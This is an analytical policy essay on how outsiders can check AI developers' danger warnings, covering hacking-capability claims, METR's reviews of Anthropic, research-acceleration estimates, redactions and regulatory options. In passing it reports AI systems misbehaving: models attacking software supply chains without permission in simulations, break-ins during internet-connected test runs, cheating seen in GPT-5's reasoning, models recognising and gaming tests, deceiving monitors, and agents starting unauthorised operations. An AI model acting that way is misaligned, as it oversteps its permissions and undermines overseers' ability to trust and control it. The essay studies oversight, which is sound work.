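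OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September but let only a small group of testers use its most advanced hacking abilities. On 28 September AISI reported that in simulations Astra attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

A fair assessment of OpenAI's warnings should also count the dangers it failed to warn about. It had rated GPT-5.6 Sol only High in cybersecurity, and Sol was then involved in the break-in at Hugging Face. The rating wasn't necessarily wrong, since a model rated High can still do damage and a more capable model was also involved. But OpenAI warned about Astra a month after the worst public incident, which involved other models.

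### When no disaster follows

A company that warns about a model usually adds safeguards or delays its release. If nothing terrible happens, that alone doesn't show whether the danger was imaginary, as critics may say, or the precautions worked, as the company may say.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that a warning is correct. If it is, the chance of a disaster within a year is 60% without safeguards and 6% with them. If it isn't, there will be no disaster. A year without a disaster should lower the reader's estimate to 29% if there were no safeguards, but only to 48% if there were.

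A company can abuse this argument by claiming to have prevented every disaster that doesn't happen. The absence of harm neither confirms nor refutes its warning. To show that its safeguards worked, the company needs evidence that someone would have caused the harm and that the safeguards stopped them.

Downloadable models with abilities like those of Mythos will provide such evidence for hacking, because attackers can remove the models' safeguards. If attacks on poorly defended networks rise soon after these models appear, Anthropic's warning will look justified. If attackers have the models for a year and little changes, it will look exaggerated, unless defenders have improved a great deal.

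Once software makers have repaired the flaws, Anthropic can publish its reports, and independent experts can check how serious the flaws were. Investigators can then look for attacks on computers that lack the repairs. If criminals break into those computers but fail against repaired ones, Project Glasswing prevented real harm. But if nobody ever tries to use most of the flaws, the thousands of "critical" findings mattered less than their number suggests.

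Developers also hold records of the dangerous requests that their safeguards blocked. A count of these requests would be misleading, because it would include those from students and curious users. An outside body could read a random sample and judge how many came from people with the skill and apparent intention to do harm. If it found several, the precaution probably achieved something, but if it found none, either the threat was small or serious attackers had gone elsewhere.

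Biology has no equally good substitute for larger laboratory trials. Blocked requests might show what someone intended, but not whether they would have succeeded with the model's help.

The table grades the four cases by the same questions.

| Warning | Main claim | Who got access | What they found | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | People would misuse its convincing text | The public, in stages over nine months | Convincing text, but no strong evidence of misuse | How much misuse went unnoticed |
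| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | It could find and exploit serious flaws in major software | Chosen partners and AISI from April | A large advance in long attacks, soon matched by GPT-5.5; small models also found some of the flaws | How it does against active defenders, and what criminals would have done with it |
| Biological weapons, 2025–26 | Models might help novices or state programmes | Customers, with safeguards; a few outside testers, with fewer | Expert-level answers, but no clear benefit to novices in a 2025 trial | Whether current models help people make a weapon |
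| GPT-6 Astra, August–September 2026 | Critical hacking ability, at first only not ruled out | Irregular and AISI; customers from September, with restrictions | Much better than Sol, but Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets | Whether it can break into many hardened systems, and whether its safeguards will hold |

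## What outside evaluators can check inside the companies

Outsiders could judge most of those warnings only because they eventually got to use the model, or another about as capable. They may never get to use some of the models that companies keep for their own work. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and had released none of them by early November, according to the Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Nearly everything the public knows about them comes from the company or from the few evaluators it has let in.

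Outside evaluators can confirm more when a company lets them see more. Some read only the company's own report, while a few now work in its offices.

### From reading a report to working in the office

A reader who has only a company's report can check whether its conclusion follows from the evidence in it. In the August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the argument about misalignment has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The reader can ask whether these claims, if true, would justify Anthropic's rating.

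Outside evaluators can find weaknesses in a company's reasoning by reading its report. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the models. METR considered the survey little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the way Anthropic had framed the questions, and METR's earlier finding that people answer such surveys inaccurately. thezvi complained that in several places in the August report Anthropic conceded versions of his objections but kept its conclusions. Readers can't tell from a report alone whether its figures are right or what the company left out.

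An evaluator who can also query the model can confirm that it has an ability, as AISI did with Mythos. If the model fails a test, the result is harder to interpret, partly because the company may have supplied a weaker version than the one its staff use. In 2025, METR addressed part of this problem by sending OpenAI an "assurance checklist" of questions about GPT-5. METR reported in its *Progress Report* (2025) that OpenAI's answers made it more confident that its test results were not misleading. A company could lie in its answers, but lying to an evaluator in writing is riskier for the company than not answering.

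An evaluator needs a version of a model without safeguards to check what a thief could do with a stolen copy. OpenAI gave METR such a version of GPT-5.6 Sol. Seeing the model's written reasoning also helps. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning and found many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was probably not doing badly on purpose.

Tests can't settle claims about what has already happened inside a company. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, a week after Representative Casar's office had asked it whether there were only three. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company's first search had missed some test runs that also had internet access. Staff noticed the gap while assembling records to share with METR. They then scanned about 481 million records, had Claude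 review the 9.2 million that this first pass flagged, and found no other case of similar severity.

An evaluator with access to the records could test the wider search by hiding invented incidents among them and counting how many it finds. This would be more useful than reading a random sample, which couldn't confirm the result. Someone who read 3,000 records and found no break-in could conclude only that fewer than about one record in a thousand contains one, which would still allow 481,000 such records. The wider search did find all four known incidents again, but four out of four is compatible with a detection rate as low as 40%, and Anthropic already knew what those four looked like.

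Even an evaluator with extensive internal data usually gets only what it thought to request. An evaluator who works in the company's office can ask colleagues what else exists, which makes it harder for the company to leave out an awkward document, deliberately or by accident. They can also check claims about the company's practices, such as whether staff follow its published safety rules. Even with full access, an evaluator can only forecast what a model that hasn't been trained yet will be able to do.

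### Four METR engagements compared

In 2026 METR published four reports, produced on very different terms. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, gave METR's opinion of that section of the August report. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (METR, 2026) followed on 5 November. The same day METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's work.

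| Engagement | What METR saw | The company's power over publication | Redactions | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Each company's best internal models, their written reasoning and private data | No veto, but each company could leave silently and withhold its own private information | Some, which METR noted only if it thought them highly relevant | Agents inside the companies could plausibly start small operations without permission, but could not make them hard to stop |
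| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto, and a right to redact anything | None | Risk is low, but the method is open to question |
| Automated-research review, 5 November | A private version of the report and extensive internal data | Right to redact non-public information | METR described all the important ones | Risk was low, but Anthropic may have crossed an early warning threshold |
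| Acceleration study, 5 November | Eleven weeks' access to internal data and staff | Right to redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence | Models are improving about twice as fast as before |

The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not block METR's conclusions, an improvement on earlier arrangements. But any of them could have dropped out before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have told anyone. So although four companies stayed to the end, readers can't know whether a fifth started and left when it saw what METR was finding.

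METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the four companies. That probably made it easier to get them all to take part, but the result doesn't help a customer or regulator who wants to know which company runs the greatest risk.

The October review came five months later and had worse terms. METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, had taken it on before Anthropic announced new rules for evaluators. They read only the internal report, called their own review "relatively lightweight", and gave Anthropic the right to veto it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made minor changes after its comments but kept all their conclusions. The table's summary of their findings comes from *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, where thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that risk was low. He appears to mean this review. The reviewers knew about the veto while they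 wrote, so it could have influenced them even if Anthropic never used it, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

When METR reviewed the section on automated research, it could compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

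Although nobody can measure research speed well enough to tell 1.97 from 2, a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic's research speedup was safely below a factor of two, while Anthropic considered it plausible that it was above. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR still agreed with Anthropic that the models the report covered, those that existed on 15 July, posed a low risk of catastrophe.

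Only someone who has read both the redacted and unredacted versions of a report can catch this sort of discrepancy. METR has been able to do so since its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in October 2025, for which it read drafts of both (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025)). In March 2026, METR reviewed an unredacted copy of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and promised to publish an updated review if Anthropic's revised public version differed in any way that affected METR's opinion (METR 2026).

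### The study of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's study addressed the claim that unreleased models are speeding up AI progress by helping to build their successors. If they are, dangerous abilities could arrive sooner than past trends suggest.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on test scores, training, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). thezvi quotes METR's fuller list, which also includes internal surveys, the company's spending on AI agents and documents about research that models had done on their own. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and in a few cases Anthropic withheld relevant information altogether.

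The main result comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

METR's estimate includes models that outsiders have never used. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 in Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR had data from newer, unreleased models. thezvi points out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that there had been a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace. That argument is much harder to make with the internal models included. Outsiders could not have reached METR's conclusion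 from public evidence.

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only one way of analysing the scores. Other reasonable analyses by METR gave estimates from 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make some of the apparent acceleration only a correction, or because other companies tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does. METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

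That judgement applies to well-specified tasks. The index is weighted towards tasks whose answers are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate how much the models have improved at other tasks. METR also acknowledged that Anthropic's growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic now makes two years of progress in a year, AI accounts for about 0.8 of the extra year of progress.

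This is a much weaker finding than the acceleration itself. The pace changed in late 2025, when METR says other causes probably played a large part, so the finding holds only if AI's contribution grew quickly while those causes faded. That may well have happened, since the models improved a great deal in 2026. But the index can't separate progress due to AI from progress due to a good idea from someone at Anthropic.

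The staff's own estimates are larger. In informal Slack polls, employees using the most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, with Mythos 5, they had reported about half that gain. METR called the polls very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same amount.

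A large speedup for individuals can produce a much smaller one for the company. Suppose AI makes 55% of the work in a project 12 times as fast and does nothing for the other 45%, such as waiting for a training run to finish. The project then takes about half as long as before (0.45 + 0.55/12 ≈ 0.50), so the company works only about twice as fast. The overall effect could be much smaller or larger depending on how much of the work AI can speed up, so the polls can't show how much faster the company works, even if everyone answered accurately.

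Anthropic had published its own figures in September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The 26% is a share of the work, so it is hard to compare with METR's estimate of speed. If Claude did that share instantly and the rest went no faster, all the work would take 74% as long, a speed-up of about 1.35 times. Most of a doubling in speed would therefore have to come from Claude helping people with the work they still lead. This fits what staff told METR, that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less by working entirely alone.

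According to thezvi, Anthropic also estimated in its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress had sped up by a factor of at least 1.5. METR's later estimate is higher but compatible with Anthropic's.

The agreement between Anthropic's and METR's estimates would be more reassuring if METR had measured progress separately. METR did its own analysis, but it used scores that Anthropic supplied. If Anthropic's tests overstate how much its newer models have improved, both estimates will be too high.

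### What the public has to take on METR's word

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions freely, but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

The missing parts include the analysis of bottlenecks, such as shortages of data or computing power, that might slow progress again. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress within 12 months. This is probably the study's most important finding for anyone making a forecast, but outsiders cannot check it. METR itself was not confident in the finding, because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

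thezvi infers from the redactions that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to make. He may be right, but METR did not go that far. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine them. Evidence can be informative because it narrows down the possibilities, without making the acceleration look any larger. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

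Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make it harder to check METR's conclusions. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster. He promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

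Anthropic has a good reason not to publish the methods that doubled its pace, since a list of them would be very useful to a rival. But that doesn't justify keeping the evidence from everybody. Anthropic could show the full report to a second evaluator, who would say publicly whether METR's conclusions follow from it. Rivals would learn nothing new, and the public would no longer depend on METR's reading alone. thezvi would go further and have Congress demand the full report.

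For now, METR's record is the main reason to believe its account of the hidden evidence. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and said that the August one understated the acceleration. thezvi also notes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming what it already believed. METR could still be mistaken, particularly since some of the team disagreed with each other about how to read the data.

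### Who grants access and who pays

METR does not accept payment for assessing risks, according to its *Featured Research*. Donors fund it, and its *Updates* lists about $71 million in commitments raised in the six months to August 2026. But companies do give METR free use of their models. For this study, METR used most of the free usage Anthropic provided to analyse data.

Because METR is funded by donations, it doesn't have to please a paying client, but donations introduce another bias. People who give money to study the dangers of AI presumably think the dangers are serious, and an evaluator that kept finding none might have trouble raising another $71 million. METR's agreement that Anthropic's July models posed little risk is some evidence against this bias.

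Companies have more leverage over evaluators through access than through money. METR was unusually frank about this in its Frontier Risk Report, which says that its work depends on strong relationships with the companies, and that this affected the terms it offered them and how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its assessment. A careful evaluator might leave out such claims anyway, but METR needed these companies' cooperation, and readers can't check each decision. A commenter on METR's post argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

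METR set out its approach to risk assessment on 14 October. It may now tell readers whether a company has used its right to redact, and whether METR's findings depend significantly on the missing information. In the earlier Frontier Risk Report, METR disclosed redactions only when it thought them highly relevant. In its review of Anthropic's February report, it did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave evidence out (METR).

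Anthropic announced the new arrangements the next day in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six METR employees got company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment staff have. They can publish without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues.

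The acceleration study came out three weeks later but did not follow these rules. McCandlish said it had begun well before the new arrangement and was separate from it. The next study by the METR team in Anthropic's offices will be a good test of the promise. Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", is much broader than the categories CNA lists. If Anthropic keeps to those categories, METR should be able to publish much of what it had to leave out in November. If Anthropic interprets "model architecture" broadly enough to cover the same material, METR can say so, and readers will learn that the new terms changed less than they appeared to.

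Six people may also be too few. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs as saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic had compared the arrangement to the inspectors regulators station in large banks, and Krell replied that banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. The acceleration study took about 27 person-weeks to answer one question at one company. At that rate, six people doing nothing else could finish about ten such studies a year, which is enough to check the most important claims in a risk report but far too few to notice every problem the company hasn't mentioned.

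Anthropic also decides which evaluators get access. So far, only METR has the highest level. Evaluators at the middle level get less information but can publish without approval, while those at the lowest level need Anthropic's permission to publish. The terms don't appear to prevent Anthropic from ending the arrangement, although doing so after a critical report would look very bad.

Every evaluator who holds a company's secrets is another target for thieves, which is one fairly good reason for companies to admit few of them. METR had two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and attackers later probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

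### Proofs and repaired software

Outsiders need no access when they can examine what a model has produced. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model in a post called *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many include proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but that takes far less work than checking a long argument line by line. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

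Mathematics is such good evidence because answers can be hard to find but easy to check. Working out by hand which two numbers multiply to give 8,051 takes a while, but anyone can quickly confirm that 83 × 97 is correct, even if the person who found the answer is dishonest or has a financial interest in it.

Even when a proof is correct, outsiders have only the company's word for how much people helped, how many failed attempts were thrown away and how much computing power the successful one took. The number of manuscripts is evidence against heavy human help, since OpenAI's staff would find it very hard to write hundreds of new results in secret and pass them off as a model's. A single result is weaker evidence. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mills reported, for example, could owe a lot to the Anthropic mathematician who presented it. Many announced proofs of the hypothesis have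 turned out to be wrong, and specialists can take months or years to accept a proof of a famous conjecture, so this one remains a claim until they accept it.

A repaired software flaw is nearly as good evidence as a proof. Once a company has fixed a flaw and described it, an expert can install the old version of the program and test whether the attack works. OpenBSD's repair of a flaw that Anthropic says Mythos found is evidence of this kind, though, like a proof, it doesn't show how much people helped.

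Most claims about danger leave outsiders nothing comparable to examine. If a company says that a model can't do something, the only evidence is a record of failed attempts, which can't prove the claim. To check a claim about uplift, outsiders would have to repeat the trial. A claim that models deceive their monitors is about how often they do so, and a published transcript would show at most that it happened once. Outsiders also couldn't tell whether somebody had edited the transcript unless they could see the original records. METR's finding about acceleration depends on a trend in private test scores, and the models behind the latest scores may never be released.

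In other cases the evidence exists but is too dangerous to publish. When a model finds a software flaw, the company can publish the details once the flaw is fixed. No update protects people against a new biological virus, so a company can never publish a model's instructions for making one. It can show them to a specialist body such as SecureBio. But SecureBio is on the lowest of Anthropic's three levels, so it needs Anthropic's permission to publish what it finds.

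## What policy each kind of finding can support

Governments have to decide what to do about unreleased models even though outsiders can check only some of what developers report. In the second *International AI Safety Report*, written with guidance from over 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. They recommend no particular policy. Waiting may not bring better data, however, as they found that reliable testing before release had become harder because models more often recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them.

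### How much proof to ask for

Supporters of "evidence-based" AI policy want governments to hold off on costly rules until they have good evidence of a risk. A law's costs begin at once, and legislatures are slow to repeal laws that turn out to be useless. Supporters also want evidence of marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California AI bill, writing that the state's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science".

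*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes that veto as an example of asking for too much proof. It argues the existing evidence is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for instance, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers also tend to study what is easy to measure, and a technology can work well for years before its first disaster. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies exploited such gaps by calling for more research when governments considered regulating them.

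The tobacco comparison only partly fits AI. Tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, whereas AI developers publish much of the evidence that theirs might be. The comparison fits better when developers resist disclosure, as they did in California when they fought a provision that would have made their internal risk assessments public.

Casper and colleagues also distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records. They accept that poor understanding of a risk can justify postponing substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules immediately, because those rules produce the missing evidence.

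The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest. Casper and colleagues criticise an article in which seventeen researchers asked for a high standard of proof, but the researchers asked for it only before "highly committal policy", and they also called for a registry and incident reporting. The two sides still disagree about the burden of regulation. Casper and colleagues consider the downside of making companies register their models practically negligible. That is plausible for a form that takes a day to fill in, but an audit that delays a launch by two months is also process regulation and a much larger burden, so the size of a rule's burden matters more than the category it belongs to.

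### When a measure is worth its cost

One way to compare measures is to say that a measure is worth taking when

*p* × *L* × *r* > *C*

Here *p* is the chance that the finding is right, *L* is the harm that would follow if it is right and nobody acts, *r* is the share of that harm the measure would prevent, and *C* is the cost of the measure. The lowest *p* that justifies a measure is therefore *C* / (*L* × *r*). The numbers below are invented for illustration, with *L* set at 100 and *C* in the same units.

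| Measure | Share of harm averted (*r*) | Cost (*C*) | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1% |
| Restricted release | 0.3 | 3 | 10% |
| A halt to training | 0.8 | 24 | 30% |

People who disagree about developers' honesty can still agree on some of these measures. Suppose that after a developer's warning, one reader puts the chance that the model is dangerous at 20%, and a second, who trusts the developer more, puts it at 43%. Both should support disclosure and restricted release, but only the second should consider a halt.

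A measure that passes this test is better than doing nothing, but another measure may be better still. At a *p* of 35%, a halt has a net benefit of 0.35 × 80 − 24 = 4, while restricted release has a net benefit of 0.35 × 30 − 3 = 7.5. The halt is better only when *p* is above 42%, so the second reader would barely prefer it.

The formula also leaves out the option of waiting for more information. Suppose *p* is 35% and a reliable outside test will settle the question in six months. Halting now is worth 4. Waiting, and halting only if the test confirms the danger, is worth 0.35 × (80 − 24) = 19.6 if the harm doesn't come first. Waiting is therefore better unless the danger, if real, has more than about an 80% chance of causing the harm within those six months. If *p* is 60%, that threshold falls to about 29%. This argument supports waiting only when a decisive test is on its way, and nobody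 seems to have planned laboratory trials with 2026 models.

Needlessly delaying a model's release is also easier to undo than letting people download a dangerous model. A government can lift the restriction after a few months of lost use, but nobody can get the downloaded copies back. This difference favours restrictions that expire unless officials renew them, since a bad rule is then less likely to last.

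Finally, the people who pay for a measure are often not the people it protects. Suppose a developer would bear the full cost of each measure but only 5% of the harm, so that its own *L* is 5 instead of 100. It would disclose only if *p* were above 20%. It would never restrict a release, which would cost it 3 and spare it at most 1.5 units of harm, or halt training, which would cost it 24 and spare it at most 4. Voluntary promises will thus tend to fall short even if developers believe their own findings. Lawmakers can raise the developer's share of the harm by making it liable for damage. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two federal bills that would let people sue developers over hacking by AI agents.

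Some lawmakers want to put a comparison of this kind into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). It would require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The text in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Counting the benefits is sensible, but two honest officials could easily differ tenfold in their estimates of *p* and reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

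### Disclosure and protection for whistleblowers

Weak findings, such as anonymous interviews or a developer's statement that it can't rule out a danger, are enough to justify disclosure rules, because a government only has to believe that the companies may know something important that it doesn't.

Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence. Companies would have to register their most capable models with the government, whether or not they planned to release them, and report their own risk assessments. Officials would get the full documents, and the public would get redacted versions. Officials would then know that a model like Anthropic's Model 2 existed even if the company never mentioned it in public. In February 2025, they counted nine of the 15 measures fully in place in the European Union and one in the United States, which had set up a government institute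 for AI. California has since adopted several of the others.

A law that only makes companies publish what they already know can backfire. Casper and colleagues note that lawyers commonly advise companies not to write dangers down, because an opponent could use the document in court. A careless company could comply with such a law by never looking for problems. Disclosure rules therefore need to specify which tests a company must run and which records it must keep.

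Disclosing a false warning takes some staff time and may frighten people, but it also gives sceptics the details they need to refute the warning. Publishing an overly reassuring finding may spread the mistake, though readers can catch some of these mistakes when the developer has to publish its methods as well as its conclusion.

Whistleblowers can reveal what a report left out. Protecting them would take few resources, and it would turn some of the anonymous claims of November 2026 into testimony that investigators could check. Obernolte's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect them at the federal level, but it has been in a House committee since May 2025 without a markup, the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

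### Outside audits

To justify compulsory audits, a government needs evidence that it can't rely on developers' own accounts, but it doesn't need evidence that a model is dangerous. METR provided such evidence when it compared the private and public versions of Anthropic's August report and found that the public version understated how fast the company's research was accelerating.

The quality of an audit depends heavily on access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The European Union's code of practice, which helps companies comply with its AI Act, calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define it. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels:

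- For minor updates, evaluators could question the model and read its answers, with little other information.
- For large improvements, they would also see some of the model's internal workings and get substantial information about it.
- For a step change in ability, or when a release depends on the result, they would get full access, including the ability to retrain the model.

By this scale, Claude Mythos Preview would have needed the highest level, because Anthropic called the model's ability to write attacks a step change. The level should also depend on how a government will use the audit, since evaluators need more access to support a claim that a model lacks an ability than a claim that it has one.

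If the developer has exaggerated, a good audit will probably show it, though it will cause some delay and a small risk that secrets leak. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage that risk with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts and supervised reading rooms. If the developer has been too reassuring, a hurried audit can make matters worse by repeating the mistake, because the public then hears it from two sources.

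Auditors may also go easy on companies that choose and pay them. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) says the bill would require the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, to report every year on whether these auditors are independent of the AI industry. This is worth doing, but a yearly report would come too late to correct a lenient audit of a model already in use. A government could instead assign the auditors and charge the companies a fee.

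### Rules that apply once a model reaches a threshold

A conditional rule takes effect only after a stated event, such as a model passing a test. People who expect a dangerous model next year and people who expect one in 2040 can accept the same rule, because it imposes little burden until the model exists. Test scores work well as triggers for conditional rules, provided that somebody sets the test and the required score beforehand.

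Companies already have such rules for themselves. METR found that eight of twelve safety policies specify when the company would halt development. But Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, and that it is often unclear who makes them. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so all of them could lower their standards together. The European code is firmer on one point, because signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached. They therefore have to say in advance what a more dangerous model would look like.

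A conditional rule will burden a harmless product if the model scores high because it memorised the answers, and will never take effect if the test misses a real ability. A developer that runs its own tests has a reason to run them badly, because a high score would cost it money. A government could have outsiders run the deciding test, or it could apply the rule whenever the developer can't rule the ability out, much as OpenAI did with Astra in August. Under the second approach, developers would gain nothing from weak testing. In biology, however, the rule would soon cover nearly every leading model, since the models now pass most of the tests that developers once used to rule out danger. Such wide coverage is acceptable if the rule requires better security, but very expensive if it forbids release.

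Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would let the government block AI models under certain conditions. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that outside evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department about certain imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the release or use of a model. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

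That standard is hard to meet with evidence about a model that only its developer can fully test. Baker Botts notes that no incident the leading companies have disclosed caused damage on that scale. That record doesn't show how often the law would apply, because the judge would also consider future risk. But a government lawyer whose best evidence was a set of test scores would have trouble showing that a billion-dollar loss was near. The draft protects companies well against false alarms but does much less to protect the public from findings that are too reassuring.

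The bill's scope may be narrower than David Sacks suggested when he complained that it would burden start-ups. In the framework that Anthropic published in June, the rules apply only to developers that train very large models and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. If the bill keeps those conditions, it would not apply to the small company in his example.

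### Limits on release

A government that limits a model's release needs evidence from tests of that model, with and without its safeguards, but doesn't need a forecast. Dangerous-capability evaluations are therefore well suited to release decisions, especially in cybersecurity, where outsiders can repeat a test within weeks.

Release reviews are voluntary in the United States. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 directs agencies to set up a framework for developers to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would make reviews mandatory. The National Security Agency would have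 30 days, and possibly 30 more, to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could release the model if the agency missed its deadline.

Sixty days should be enough for most hacking tests, since AISI published its first results on Mythos within two weeks of the model's announcement. It is too short for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, in which the sessions alone took eight weeks. For biology, the agency would have to rely on question-and-answer tests and expert judgement, and could tighten the safeguards later if a trial showed they were too weak.

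A limit on release based on a finding that exaggerates the danger keeps a useful model from customers, including people who would have used it to repair software. If the finding understates the danger, reviewers approve a harmful model, and their approval may make its customers less careful. Limits on release also don't apply to models that developers never release, and may encourage companies to keep their best models in-house and profit from the models' work without facing a review.

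### Limits on internal use and training

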